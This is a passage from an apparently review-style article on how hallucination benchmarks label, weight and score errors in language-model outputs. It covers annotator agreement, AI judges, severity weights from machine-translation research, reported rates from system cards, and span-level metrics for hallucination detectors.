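- **Out-dependent:** the source alone doesn't support the sentence, but the source and outside knowledge together do. One summary said that the golfer Jack Nicklaus had won the Masters Tournament six times. The source mentioned only his green jackets, which readers who follow golf know are the winner's prize.
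- **Ambiguous:** the sentence or the source has more than one reasonable reading, and the readings lead to different labels.

For Mr Lee, "he should not take amoxicillin" would be out-dependent. The note mentions only penicillin, but a doctor knows that amoxicillin is a type of penicillin. "Mr Lee told his brother that he was allergic to penicillin" would be ambiguous, because "he" could be either man.

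Of the sentences, 74% were supported, 15% were unfaithful, about 9% were out-dependent and fewer than 1% were ambiguous. How the disputed cases are counted can change a model's hallucination rate considerably. For GPT-5, 6% of sentences were unfaithful and another 16% were disputed, so its rate could range from 6% to 22%.

The new labels separate disputed sentences from clear errors, but how consistently people can apply them is uncertain. Two graduate students labelled the sentences, with one reviewing the other's work, and Ding and colleagues give no agreement coefficient. Five AI judges then looked for possible mistakes, but only among sentences without a disputed label. Ding and colleagues criticise similar labels in FaithBench, an earlier benchmark of AI summaries, as too vague to apply consistently. Their own definitions are more precise, but showing that they work better would require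 independent labels from several people.

Every language model tested with the new labels missed most of the disputed sentences, and usually called out-dependent ones faithful. With the disputed sentences removed, GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful sentences) of 82.5%, or 83.6% when it could search web pages that the annotators had saved. Ding and colleagues also measured how often detectors put pairs of sentences in the wrong order of faithfulness. The lowest error rate was 31.9%, and guessing would give 50%. Part of that error arises because they converted the predictions to yes or no, which creates ties, and each tie counts as half an error. Judging from the published shares, even a perfect yes-or-no detector would have an error rate of about 17%.

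When GPT-5 had the saved web pages, it placed over 60% of sentences in the most strongly supported class, and fewer than 4% of those were hallucinated. A hospital could use these labels to decide which sentences its doctors should check first.

### Do more annotators help?

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) gives some of the clearest evidence on repeated labelling. Its benchmark, TRIVIA+, contains 3,224 answers to questions about documents, some of them very long. Eighteen annotators labelled the sentences in these answers as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary. In the first round, two people labelled each sentence. If they disagreed, two more labelled it, and if there was still no clear majority, another two did. The researchers later removed several annotators whom a statistical model had identified as unreliable,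 and gave each remaining answer to three people.

After two rounds of training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time. When two annotators agreed, their label was right 89% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, the second figure would be about 92% with two possible labels. It should be higher with four, because people who make independent mistakes often choose different wrong labels. Annotators therefore seem to make some of the same mistakes, which extra votes can't correct.

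Chen and colleagues also created four sets of imperfect labels to see how labeling mistakes affect the measured quality of detectors. One set came from an AI judge, which was wrong about 25% of the time. The other three sets each had errors in 15% of their labels. For two of them, the researchers replaced final labels with the votes of annotators who had dissented, and for the third, they flipped labels at random.

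Random flips lowered an AI detector's measured F1 from 0.69 to 0.61, while the dissenting votes lowered it only to between 0.65 and 0.68. The researchers' explanation is that people tend to disagree about hard cases, where detectors often fail anyway, while random flips also affect easy cases that detectors get right. Testing a benchmark with random errors may therefore overstate the damage from human mistakes.

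Noise in the training labels had a small effect. Chen and colleagues' detector had an F1 of 0.66 when fine-tuned on clean labels, compared with 0.63 to 0.64 when trained on the noisy sets. They state in their introduction that realistic noise is significantly more harmful than random noise, but their training results show no significant difference between the two.

### A consistent judge can be consistently wrong

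AI judges can grade thousands of errors cheaply and often give the same answer when asked again, but that doesn't show the answer is right. A judge that always graded by the number of wrong words would give the same grades on every run, and it would rate the denial of Mr Lee's allergy as minor each time.

In *HALAS*, GPT-4o mini's severity grades were consistent from run to run (kappa above 0.79), but the study compared the model with people only on a simpler task, deciding whether a transcript contained a hallucination at all. Human annotators agreed well with one another (kappa 0.87). Even though GPT-4o mini could compare each transcript with a correct version, only 30% of the transcripts it flagged were hallucinated according to the human labels, and it missed 37% of the transcripts that humans had labeled as hallucinated. Its severity grades could be more accurate, since grading errors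 is a different task from detecting them, but consistency between runs is not evidence that they are.

TRIVIA+ shows that an AI judge's agreement with itself can be misleading. Chen and colleagues added three extra examples to their AI judge's prompt. The new version matched the original judge's labels 93.0% of the time but the human labels only 73.8% of the time. A developer who had used the original judge's labels as the answer key would have greatly overestimated the new version's accuracy.

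Running a judge many times with different instructions doesn't solve this. Liu and Chen imitated a crowd by running one language model 12 times, each time in a different role. Each word's soft label was the share of runs that marked it. This helped them predict how human annotators would split. But 12 runs of the same model share its gaps in knowledge, so they can all make the same mistake.

The evidence that AI judges agree with people is weaker for grades than for yes-or-no labels. HalluHard's yes-or-no judge matched people 88% to 97% of the time, while GPT-4o matched TREC's human judges on 56% of the three-level support labels. The tasks differ, so the number of levels may not fully explain the gap, and TREC's labels grade support rather than severity. When rating severity, the AI judges in ERRORQUAKE agreed with each other less than human raters did and often exaggerated how serious errors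 were.

A judge that graded every error one level too high would still have a perfect rank correlation with the experts, because it would put the errors in the same order. But a pharmacy that used it to reject only summaries graded 3 for harm would also reject those that deserved a 2. A fair test would have at least two experts independently grade a sample with enough severe errors, then compare the judge's grades with each expert's. A judge whose weighted kappa with each expert is 0.55 is nearly as good as another expert if the experts' kappa with each other is 0.60, but poor if theirs is 0.90.

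### The case for yes or no

Given these problems, a benchmark might do better with binary labels, which are quicker to assign and usually produce more agreement. Merging grades can't lower raw agreement, because two people who chose the same grade will still agree. If "moderate" and "severe" become one class, Ann and Ben agree on 90 errors instead of 80, and their kappa rises from 0.69 to 0.79. But kappa can also fall, as it does for Cara and Dan. They still disagree on the same 20 errors, while the agreement expected by chance goes up, so their kappa drops to 0.58.

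Cost is a stronger argument. Participants in the rewriting study took about four minutes to correct each answer, while SHROOM's fastest workers spent ten seconds on a yes-or-no vote. The answers in the rewriting study were also longer and needed more research, so not all of the difference is due to the type of label. Participants earned about $5.50 for 15 answers, so correcting each of the 150 answers four times cost around $220. AI labels are cheaper. For one language of Mu-SHROOM, Liu and Chen paid $10 to run GPT-4o and 15 cents to run DeepSeek-V3.

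With money for 5,000 yes-or-no votes, researchers could label 5,000 outputs once or 1,000 outputs five times. Labeling more outputs is often better for comparing two models' average hallucination rates, as long as annotators make similar mistakes on both. To find the outputs people disagree about, repeated votes are better.

The main objection to binary labels is that they can hide disagreement without resolving it. SHROOM's workers had only two options and still split on nearly a third of the outputs. After the majority vote, an output that three out of five workers rejected has the same label as one that all five rejected. A detector that accepts the first output therefore loses as many points as one that accepts the second. Publishing the individual votes avoids this without further annotation.

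Some disagreements call for a clearer rule instead of another label. If annotators split on whether Mr Lee's note supports "he should not take amoxicillin", the hospital can remove the confusion by telling them to accept standard medical knowledge as support. More votes would only measure how much they disagree.

### Which remedies have evidence?

Repeated labelling has stronger and more direct support than the other remedies. In TRIVIA+, accuracy rose from 77% for one annotator to 89% when two agreed.

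Asking people to correct an answer may produce more agreement than asking them to mark its errors. When Liu and colleagues had participants rewrite Mu-SHROOM's Chinese answers and treated the deleted words as hallucinations, average agreement was 76%, compared with 46% for the original marks. Rewriting forces people to decide what the correct text would be, so they may notice more errors. But the participants could use Google or GPT-4o, while the original annotators had only Wikipedia. The figures are also not corrected for chance, and people who delete most of an answer will often delete the same words by chance.

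Fewer levels should help when annotators can't tell neighbouring grades apart, as in ERRORQUAKE's pilot. Giving no credit for partial support also brought TREC's average human and AI scores closer together. Neither result shows that people would grade more accurately if they had fewer options from the start.

Worked examples are a sensible way to explain what each grade means, but their effect is harder to establish. Ding and colleagues trained their annotators on standard examples and a quiz of difficult cases, but did not test an untrained group. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy only after training, so we can't tell from the 77% accuracy how much the training helped.

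Expertise helps only if it is relevant. In the rewriting study, participants from outside computer science deleted 25% more text than those with a computing background. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because many questions were about history or art, and most participants from outside computer science had studied the humanities. Even experts can disagree, as the clinicians in the Nigerian study did about safety.

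Discussion can correct an oversight, such as a doctor missing a line in Mr Lee's note. It can also lead people to agree with whoever is more senior or confident. TREC's human judges may have deferred to GPT-4o in the same way when they could see its labels. Researchers therefore need to measure agreement before annotators see one another's grades, even if the benchmark uses the grades they settle on after discussion.

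## How should graded errors be combined into one score for a model?

Even when annotators agree on the grades, the method used to combine them into one score can affect which model ranks higher. Suppose two systems each summarise 100 patient notes. System X makes 20 minor errors, such as giving the wrong admission date. System Y makes 5 minor errors and 5 major ones, such as denying a recorded allergy. Y makes half as many errors, but X makes none that could seriously hurt a patient.

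If a minor error counts as 1 point and a major error as $w$ points, X scores 20 and Y scores $5+5w$, where lower is better. The scores are equal when $w$ is 3, so anyone who thinks a major error is more than three times as bad as a minor one should prefer X.

### The main ways to count

In the formulas below, there are $N$ outputs, and output $i$ has $m_i$ minor errors, $M_i$ major errors, $c_i$ claims and $l_i$ words. A square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The results assume that no summary has more than one error and that each summary has 10 claims and 100 words.

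| Score | Formula | X | Y | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with any error | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i [m_i+M_i>0]$ | 20% | 10% | Y |
| Outputs with a major error | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i [M_i>0]$ | 0% | 5% | X |
| Errors per claim | $\sum_i (m_i+M_i)\,/\,\sum_i c_i$ | 2% | 1% | Y |
| Errors per 1,000 words | $1000\sum_i (m_i+M_i)\,/\,\sum_i l_i$ | 2 | 1 | Y |
| Worst-pooling | Grade of output $i$ = grade of its worst error | 80 clean, 20 minor | 90 clean, 5 minor, 5 major | Depends on the cut-off |
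| Weighted sum per output, $w=5$ | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (m_i+wM_i)$ | 0.20 | 0.30 | X |
| Full distribution | Number of errors at each grade | 20 minor | 5 minor, 5 major | Left to the reader |

Counting the outputs that contain any error rewards a model for producing outputs without errors, but a second error in the same output doesn't change the score. This method also rewards brevity, because a model can lower its error rate by making fewer claims per answer without making any claim more reliable.

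Counting only outputs with a major error ignores minor errors that few readers care about. But the model then gets no credit for fixing minor errors such as wrong dates, and the score depends heavily on where annotators draw the line between minor and major. The score is also noisy because major errors are rare. If a system averages five summaries with major errors per 100, about one in eight batches of 100 will contain two or fewer.

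Dividing the error total by the number of claims or words removes the reward for brevity, but it rewards padding answers with obviously true statements. The score also depends on whether claims are pooled across answers or an error rate is computed for each answer and then averaged. Suppose one answer has two claims, one of them wrong, and another has 48 correct claims. Pooling the claims gives an error rate of 2%, while averaging the two answers' rates gives 25%.

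A model can also make fewer errors by refusing to answer. On the short factual questions of SimpleQA, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives an error rate of 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 75% for the older o4-mini. The newer model gave slightly fewer correct answers, 22% against 24%. According to *Why language models hallucinate*, it declined to answer 52% of the time, compared with 1% for o4-mini. Many users would still prefer the newer model, but a reader who saw only the error rates might conclude that it knows far more than o4-mini.

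Worst-pooling grades a summary by its worst error and ignores the number of errors, while a weighted sum counts them all. Under worst-pooling, summary A of Mr Lee's note is minor, and B and C are both major. If a minor error counts as 1 point and a major error as 5, A gets 1 point, B gets 5, and C gets 20 if each of its four claims is a major error. The sum makes C look four times as bad as B, although a doctor is much more likely to notice that C describes someone else.

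Ranking models by worst-pooled grades also requires a cut-off or a points scale. If a clean summary gets 0 points, a minor grade 1 and a major grade 2, with lower totals being better, Y beats X by 15 points to 20. If a major grade counts for 5 points instead, X beats Y by 20 to 30.

Publishing the full distribution of error grades lets readers choose their own weights. A model can still improve every number in that distribution by writing less, so a benchmark also needs to show the number of correct claims.

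### When the choice of weight matters

Researchers can test whether a ranking depends on the weight by recalculating it for every weight that someone might reasonably choose. This is a sensitivity analysis. For two systems, one number is enough, the weight at which they tie:

$$w^*=\frac{m_X-m_Y}{M_Y-M_X}=\frac{20-5}{5-0}=3$$

Here $m$ and $M$ are each system's total minor and major errors. A hospital may not know whether a denied allergy is 20 or 200 times as bad as a wrong date, but it should choose X either way. The tie point is uncertain, though. If Y had by chance made only two major errors, the tie point would be 7.5 instead of 3.

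Sometimes one system is better under every weight. Suppose system Z makes 7 minor errors and 2 major ones:

| Weight of a major error | X | Y | Z | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 9 | Z |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 13 | Z |
| 5 | 20 | 30 | 17 | Z |
| 10 | 20 | 55 | 27 | X |

Z makes more minor errors than Y but beats it at any weight of 1 or more. Rewriting the score shows why:

$$m+wM=(m+M)+(w-1)M$$

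Z has fewer errors in total (9 against 10) and fewer major errors (2 against 5), so both terms are smaller. With more than two grades, the same test compares the number of errors at each grade or worse. If one system has a lower count each time, it scores better under any weights that rise with severity. This test cannot rank X and Z, because Z has fewer errors in total but X has fewer major ones. Their order changes at a weight of 6.5.

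### Where translation researchers got their weights

Researchers in machine translation have been adding up graded errors for years, mostly with the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) framework. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) adapted MQM to evaluate the best systems from the 2020 competition of WMT, the main conference on machine translation. Professional translators marked at most five errors in each segment (one or more sentences) and gave each error a type and a severity.

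| Label | Meaning | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Could confuse or mislead the reader, because the meaning changes significantly or the error is in a prominent place | 5 |
| Minor | Noticeable, but wouldn't mislead the reader | 1 (0.1 for punctuation) |
| Neutral | A reviewer's preference, not an error | 0 |
| Non-translation | The segment is too garbled to mark separate errors | 25 for the segment |

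The MQM standard suggested 1 point for a minor error, 10 for a major one and 100 for a critical one. Freitag and colleagues dropped the "critical" category because its meaning depends on how people use the text. They then tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and resampled the ratings to see how stable the ranking of systems was. They chose 5 because it gave the best balance between a stable ranking and the ability to tell systems apart. This is a sensible way to design a competition, but the weight does not come from a study of readers, so it is not evidence that wrongly denying an allergy is as bad as getting five dates wrong.

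The new rankings were very different from WMT's. For English to German, a deliberately free human translation rose from tenth to third, behind two other human translations. For Chinese to English, WMT's raters had ranked one human translation last of nine, but it came second of ten in the new ranking. The machine system they had ranked second came ninth.

Most of this change seems to come from using experts rather than from marking errors. Freitag and colleagues asked a separate group of professional translators to rate whole segments from 0 to 6 without marking errors. Their rankings almost matched the MQM ones, except that two neighbouring systems were swapped for German and there was a tie for English. Crowd workers using the same scale ranked a machine system first for Chinese to English. Error marking still added detail and separated human and machine translations by a wider margin.

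The published averages also show that the exact weight matters little here. In English to German, the system from Tohoku University and its partners made fewer major and fewer minor errors than any other machine system, so it ranks above them at every weight. The next few places depend more on the weight, and the sixth and seventh entries would tie at a weight of about 10, the value in the MQM standard.

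Average penalties vary more between the translators who mark errors than between the machine systems. For Chinese to English, the strictest translator gave an average of 6.27 penalty points per segment and the most lenient gave 3.50, while the machine systems' averages ranged from 5.03 to 5.85. The comparison between systems was still fair because each translator marked all ten versions of the same documents. If different translators had marked different systems, a system's rank could have depended on how strict its marker was.

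### Simpler ways to mark translations

MQM is slow and needs trained annotators. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) drops MQM's error types. Annotators mark each error as minor or major, then score the whole segment from 0 to 100 while looking at their marks. This took a typical annotator 34 seconds per segment, compared with 49 for MQM. Both methods ordered about 95% of system pairs the same way as WMT's own MQM ratings. Professional translators used the simpler method for the 2024 competition, according to *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025).

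Kocmi and colleagues rank systems by the annotators' overall scores rather than by a weighted sum of errors, partly because the sum grows with length. Under MQM, a segment with two major errors loses 10 points, and two copies of it lose 20. Dividing the error counts by length to correct for this made them match the annotators' overall scores less well. For major errors, the correlation weakened from −0.52 to −0.37.

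Another way to find a weight is to fit it to the overall scores. In the weighted sum that Kocmi and colleagues found matched those scores best, a major error had a weight of 4.8, very close to 5. The annotators may partly have been repeating what they had learned in a tutorial, so this may not be fully independent support for 5. The tutorial told them to give 80% to a sentence with one minor error, and 20% or 5% to sentences with one major error. Those are deductions of 20 points for a minor error and 80 or 95 for a major one, which imply a weight of 4 to 4.75.

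The number of errors found also depends on who marks them and how. Kocmi and colleagues' MQM annotators marked 0.53 errors per segment, while WMT's had marked 3.37 in the same translations. About a third were major in both cases. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024), annotators who started from errors a program had already marked ended up with three times as many. A figure such as "two errors per 1,000 words" therefore means little unless readers know the procedure, and two such figures are comparable only if the procedure was the same.

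### FaithBench: three cut-offs, three rankings

A benchmark can avoid weights by counting everything at or beyond a chosen cut-off. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports results for three cut-offs. Ten models each summarised the same 75 passages. The researchers chose passages where popular detectors disagreed about most of the summaries, so the rates describe difficult cases, not everyday use.

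Eleven annotators marked the suspect spans. Most were specialists in hallucination detection, about half of them graduate students and half machine-learning engineers. At least two people annotated each summary, and usually three. They gave each span one of three labels:

- **Benign:** the source doesn't support the content, but it is true or reasonable enough for a reader to accept. The source mentions "President Biden" and the summary calls him "Joe Biden".
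- **Questionable:** people could disagree about whether it is a hallucination. A delay of 2 hours 45 minutes becomes "almost 3 hours".
- **Unwanted:** a clear hallucination that is not benign. The source mentions someone ordering a pizza, and the summary adds that it was "yummy".

Bao and colleagues then used worst-pooling, ordering the labels from best to worst as consistent (no hallucination), benign, questionable and unwanted. This order mixes severity with doubt, because "questionable" means that people may disagree, yet it ranks as worse than a clear but harmless addition. The scale also doesn't distinguish mild errors from dangerous ones, since all three summaries of Mr Lee's note would be "unwanted".

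Worst-pooling also makes the result depend on the number of annotators, because a summary gets the most severe label any of them gave. If each annotator independently has a 10% chance of wrongly marking a clean summary as unwanted, the summary has a 19% chance of a wrong label with two annotators and a 27% chance with three. Discussion between annotators should remove some of these mistakes.

Annotators agreed less when intermediate labels were included. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.749 for "consistent" against "unwanted", 0.679 with "benign" as a third class, and 0.582 with "questionable" as the third class and "benign" merged into "consistent". (The first version of the paper instead describes the 0.679 as a two-class comparison with "benign" merged into "consistent".) These figures are for labels assigned after the annotators had discussed their disagreements. When they worked independently,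 alpha was sometimes as low as 0.

The table gives the share of each model's summaries at or beyond each cut-off, with its rank in brackets:

| Model | Unwanted only | Plus questionable | Plus benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0% (1) | 53.3% (1) | 66.7% (2) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.0% (2) | 53.3% (1) | 61.3% (1) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.0% (3) | 54.7% (3) | 68.0% (3) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.0% (3) | 61.3% (4) | 82.7% (7) |
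| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.3% (5) | 66.7% (6) | 77.3% (5) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 56.0% (6) | 64.0% (5) | 69.3% (4) |
| Phi-3 mini | 65.3% (7) | 74.7% (7) | 80.0% (6) |
| Command R | 68.0% (8) | 84.0% (10) | 92.0% (10) |
| Mistral 7B | 69.3% (9) | 77.3% (8) | 84.0% (8) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.3% (10) | 78.7% (9) | 85.3% (9) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet drops from joint third to seventh because 16 of its 75 summaries contained a benign addition and nothing worse. It also fell in Bao, Li and colleagues' first version of *FaithBench* (2024), which had fewer summaries (660), from fourth to fifth and then to seventh. A reader who wants helpful context might still prefer Claude's summaries to Gemini's, but a hospital that wants only information from the note might not prefer them.

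The three columns also show whether one model dominates another, since each gives the share of summaries at a certain grade or worse. Llama 3.1 70B has lower rates than Gemini in all three, so it scores better under any weights that follow FaithBench's order. Claude had fewer unwanted summaries than Gemini (36 to 42) but more with any label (62 to 52), so their ranking depends on the weights.

With only 75 summaries per model, both gaps could be partly luck. If the summaries are independent, Claude's lower count of unwanted hallucinations is a difference of about one standard error, and its higher count of benign additions is a difference of about two. The evidence for the second difference is therefore stronger.

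### What AI laboratories report

OpenAI used two levels of severity in the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, a document about the model's safety and testing. An AI grader with web access checked answers to prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations and looked for minor and major errors. The card describes the improvements in percentages, and a chart, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, has the underlying rates:

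| Model | Incorrect claims, minor or major | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The two rates rank o3 and GPT-4o differently. o3 had a slightly lower share of incorrect claims but more responses with a major error, perhaps because it made more claims per response. The last column helps show whether a model improved by writing less. gpt-5-main gave 13% fewer correct claims per response than GPT-4o, so brevity could explain some of its 44% drop in responses with a major error, but brevity less easily explains its 26% drop in the error rate per claim.

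The grader is a weak point. It agreed with people about whether a claim was correct 75% of the time. OpenAI says that when they disagreed, the grader had usually found a real error, but it doesn't report how often they agreed on which errors were major.

OpenAI still reported both rates for GPT-5.2, according to Aigazine, whose article also shows that results are hard to compare between system cards. GPT-5 Thinking's rate of incorrect claims fell from 4.5% in the original results to 1.1% in the newer ones, but the share of its responses with major errors rose from 4.8% to 7.3%, so the prompts, the grader or the model version must have changed.

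Later reports use different measures. Claimer's *Public evidence library* lists two improvements claimed by OpenAI for GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026: 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on medical, legal and financial prompts, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in conversations where users had flagged an error. Choosing high-stakes topics is a rough substitute for grading severity, because a medical answer can also contain trivial mistakes.

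The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports no separate rate for major errors. It uses conversations in which users had flagged mistakes by earlier models, and measures how often a response contains any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. The second measure partly reflects importance, since a user cared enough to report the error. But users can only flag errors they notice, so a patient who doesn't know that a drug is dangerous for them won't report advice to take it.

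The same card adjusts for length in its health tests, where longer answers tend to score higher. On HealthBench Professional, a test of answers for clinicians, a response loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and shorter responses gain points. The hallucination section describes no such adjustment, although a rate for "any error" favours short answers.

Even a single headline rate can be hard to interpret. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that the hallucination rate in Astra's launch post changed from 4.2% to 2%, then back to 4.2%. OpenAI said that it had made corrections and that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford told Forlini that the system card doesn't give the number of test items in OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark. A rate of 4.2% would have a margin of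 error of about 1.8 points with 500 items and about 0.6 with 5,000. Without the number of items, readers can't tell how much of such a change could be noise.

Anthropic has reported wrong answers separately from admissions of uncertainty. On a multilingual test of factual knowledge, Claude Mythos Preview, which is no longer its latest model, was wrong 12.1% of the time and "unsure" 55.2% of the time, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of the model's system card. The "unsure" rate shows how often the model avoids guessing, but neither figure separates minor errors from major ones.

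## How do graded labels change the evaluation of a detector?

Under yes-or-no labels, a detector gets full marks for flagging all three summaries of Mr Lee's note, even if it flagged summary A because of the word "pneumonia", which is correct. If the labels also record where each error is, researchers can check whether the detector flagged the words that are actually wrong, and if they record severity, whether it found the serious errors.

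### Scoring a marked span

Suppose the answer key for summary A marks the seven characters of "2 March". A detector's marks often start or end somewhere else, so researchers need a rule for near misses. Here are four:

- **Exact-span F1** counts a predicted span as correct only if it starts and ends exactly where a true span does.
- **Character F1** applies precision and recall to individual characters.
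- **Intersection over union (IoU)** is the overlap measure that Mu-SHROOM uses as its main score.
- **Span Coverage F1**, which Belikova and Rykov proposed in October 2026, counts a predicted span as correct if it lies entirely inside a true span. It counts a true span as found if at least one predicted span lies inside it.

If $P$ is the set of characters the detector marks and $G$ the set in the answer key, then

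$$\text{character F1}=\frac{2|P\cap G|}{|P|+|G|}\qquad\qquad \text{IoU}=\frac{|P\cap G|}{|P\cup G|}$$

The table scores four possible marks against "2 March":

| The detector marks | Exact-span F1 | Character F1 | IoU | Span Coverage F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "2 March" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "2" | 0 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 1 |
| "on 2 March" | 0 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0 |
| The whole sentence (50 characters) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0 |

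Marking only "2" gets nearly the same character F1 and IoU as marking the whole sentence, even though it shows a doctor exactly where the error is instead of leaving nine words to check. Span Coverage F1 gives the two markings different scores, but it gives no credit for marking "on 2 March", which most readers would accept.

The best rule depends on how the marks are used. If the hospital's software highlights them for a doctor, marking only "2" is enough. If it deletes them, marking only "2" is a bad choice because the summary would then read "on March". The choice between character F1 and IoU matters less. For a single output, F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so both metrics rank marks in the same order, but their averages over many outputs can rank two detectors differently.

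### The same marks, very different scores

Belikova and Rykov measured how much the rule matters, using 154 English answers from Mu-SHROOM and 1,665 sets of marks by individual annotators. The rules diverge most when one person's marks lie inside another's. The researchers treated each annotator in turn as a detector and used the other annotators' marks as the answer key. One version of the key contained the characters that most of the others had marked, and a broader version contained every character that any of them marked.

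| Rule | Key: majority of the others | Key: any of the others | Marks inside the broader key | One character per true span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-span F1 | 0.288 | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.014 |
| Character F1 | 0.653 | 0.568 | 0.605 | 0.057 |
| IoU | 0.561 | 0.462 | 0.503 | 0.031 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.410 | 0.750 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Broadening the key lowers three of the scores and nearly doubles the fourth, though the annotators' marks stay the same. The third column covers 376 cases in which the annotator's marks lay inside the broader key, and those marks score from 0.03 to 1.

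The first column also helps in interpreting a detector's score. One person's hallucination marks match those of the majority of other people with a character F1 of only about 0.65, so a detector with a similar score may be doing as well as the labels allow.

The last column shows the weakness of Span Coverage F1. Marking a single character in each true span covers only 3.1% of the hallucinated text but earns a perfect score. Belikova and Rykov therefore recommend reporting Span Coverage F1 alongside character F1 or IoU.

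A detector can also exploit IoU in the opposite way, by marking every character. Its IoU is then the share of the text that is hallucinated, so it scores highest on answers that are mostly hallucinated. Vemula and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *keepitsimple at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, entered a detector in Mu-SHROOM that ranked 18th on average among more than 40 submissions. The baseline that marked every character still beat it in three of the 14 languages. In Swedish, for example, the baseline's IoU was 0.54 and the detector's was 0.40. On Mu-SHROOM's second measure, the correlation with soft labels, the baseline scored 0.1 or less in every language.

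Character counts also give long errors more weight than short ones, as *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) points out about the character F1 used in a translation competition. Suppose a summary of Mr Lee's note contains two false statements, "He lives with his sister." (25 characters) and "no known allergies" (18 characters). A detector that finds only the statement about his sister has a character F1 of 0.74, while one that finds only the statement about allergies has 0.59.

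### Seven detectors on nine test sets

Huang and Lane (2026), in *SHAM-Bench*, put existing human-marked datasets into one format so that detectors could face all of them under the same rules. The benchmark has 6,461 examples in nine test sets, covering summaries, translations, biographies, descriptions of structured data and two kinds of question answering. Its span score is an F1 calculated on tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of characters. For the sentence score, a sentence counts as hallucinated if any part of it overlaps a marked span. The table gives the average over the six tasks:

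| Detector | How it learned | Span F1 | Sentence F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth's own detector | Trained on RAGTruth's human labels | 0.518 | 0.638 |
| GPT-5-mini with reasoning | Follows a prompt, no extra training | 0.498 | 0.691 |
| LettuceDetect | Trained on RAGTruth's human labels | 0.482 | 0.638 |
| FAVA | Trained on planted errors | 0.381 | 0.540 |
| PsiloQA | Trained on AI-labelled answers | 0.239 | 0.484 |
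| MiniCheck | Trained on synthetic claims | – | 0.632 |
| AlignScore | Trained on 15 existing datasets | – | 0.595 |

GPT-5-mini ranks second on spans but first on sentences, where the exact boundaries of a mark hardly matter. Its prompt follows the method that Huang, Lane and others entered in Mu-SHROOM. On Mu-SHROOM's English answers, it scored a span F1 of 0.642, close to the 0.65 for a human annotator in the Mycelium experiment, although the two studies use slightly different units and answer keys.

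The top span score, from RAGTruth's detector, depends heavily on data from RAGTruth itself, which supplies two of the six tasks entirely and part of a third. Without those two tasks, the detector's average falls to 0.40, and GPT-5-mini leads with 0.46. On summaries alone, the detector beats GPT-5-mini on RAGTruth's test set (0.835 to 0.541) but trails it on FaithBench (0.323 to 0.387) and on an older set by Zhou and colleagues (0.357 to 0.514).

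Some of that fall from 0.835 comes from how F1 treats clean outputs. If neither the key nor the detector marks anything, the score is 1. If the detector marks a single character of a clean output, the score is 0, as low as if it had marked every word. *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (2025) identifies this as a defect of F1, because it can give small and large mistakes the same score of 0.

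SHAM-Bench scores a detector 1 on a clean example if it marks nothing and 0 if it marks anything, so datasets with many clean outputs are easier for a detector that rarely marks anything. Qwen3-4B, a small model, averaged 0.13 on clean examples when it answered directly and 0.67 when it reasoned first, which means it left 13% of them unmarked in the first case and 67% in the second. About two thirds of the RAGTruth responses that Liu and colleagues tested contain no marked span. SHAM-Bench has the same number of RAGTruth responses, and if they are the same ones, a detector that never marked anything would average about 0.65 on them. Of the five detectors that mark spans, only the two trained on RAGTruth score higher than that, with 0.71 for LettuceDetect and 0.78 for RAGTruth's own detector. GPT-5-mini averages 0.56 and FAVA 0.57.

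Detectors can earn few such easy points on Zhou's set, because 91% of its responses contain hallucinations. The change in rank is therefore the most convincing evidence that trained detectors transfer badly. RAGTruth's detector easily beats GPT-5-mini on RAGTruth's summaries but loses to it on both other sets.

A different span rule can change a detector's score even more. In *ENOKI*, Rykov, Ionov and colleagues (2026) tested the large version of LettuceDetect on Mu-SHROOM with Span Coverage F1, and it scored 1.23 out of 100. In SHAM-Bench, its token F1 on Mu-SHROOM's English answers is 46.3 out of 100. The two studies gave the detector different evidence and averaged the results differently, but the rule probably explains much of the gap. Token F1 gives partial credit for marks that are too wide, while Span Coverage F1 gives none. In SHAM-Bench, LettuceDetect found 88% of the hallucinated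 tokens, but only 37% of the tokens it marked were hallucinated.

Rykov and colleagues' detector, Enoki, benefits from the same rule. It breaks an answer into small facts, checks each one and marks only the newest piece of an unsupported fact, so its marks tend to be short. Its best version scored 52 on Mu-SHROOM. Belikova and Rykov, who proposed the measure, also worked on Enoki. The team set the detectors' thresholds to maximise Span Coverage F1 wherever a dataset had labelled training examples.

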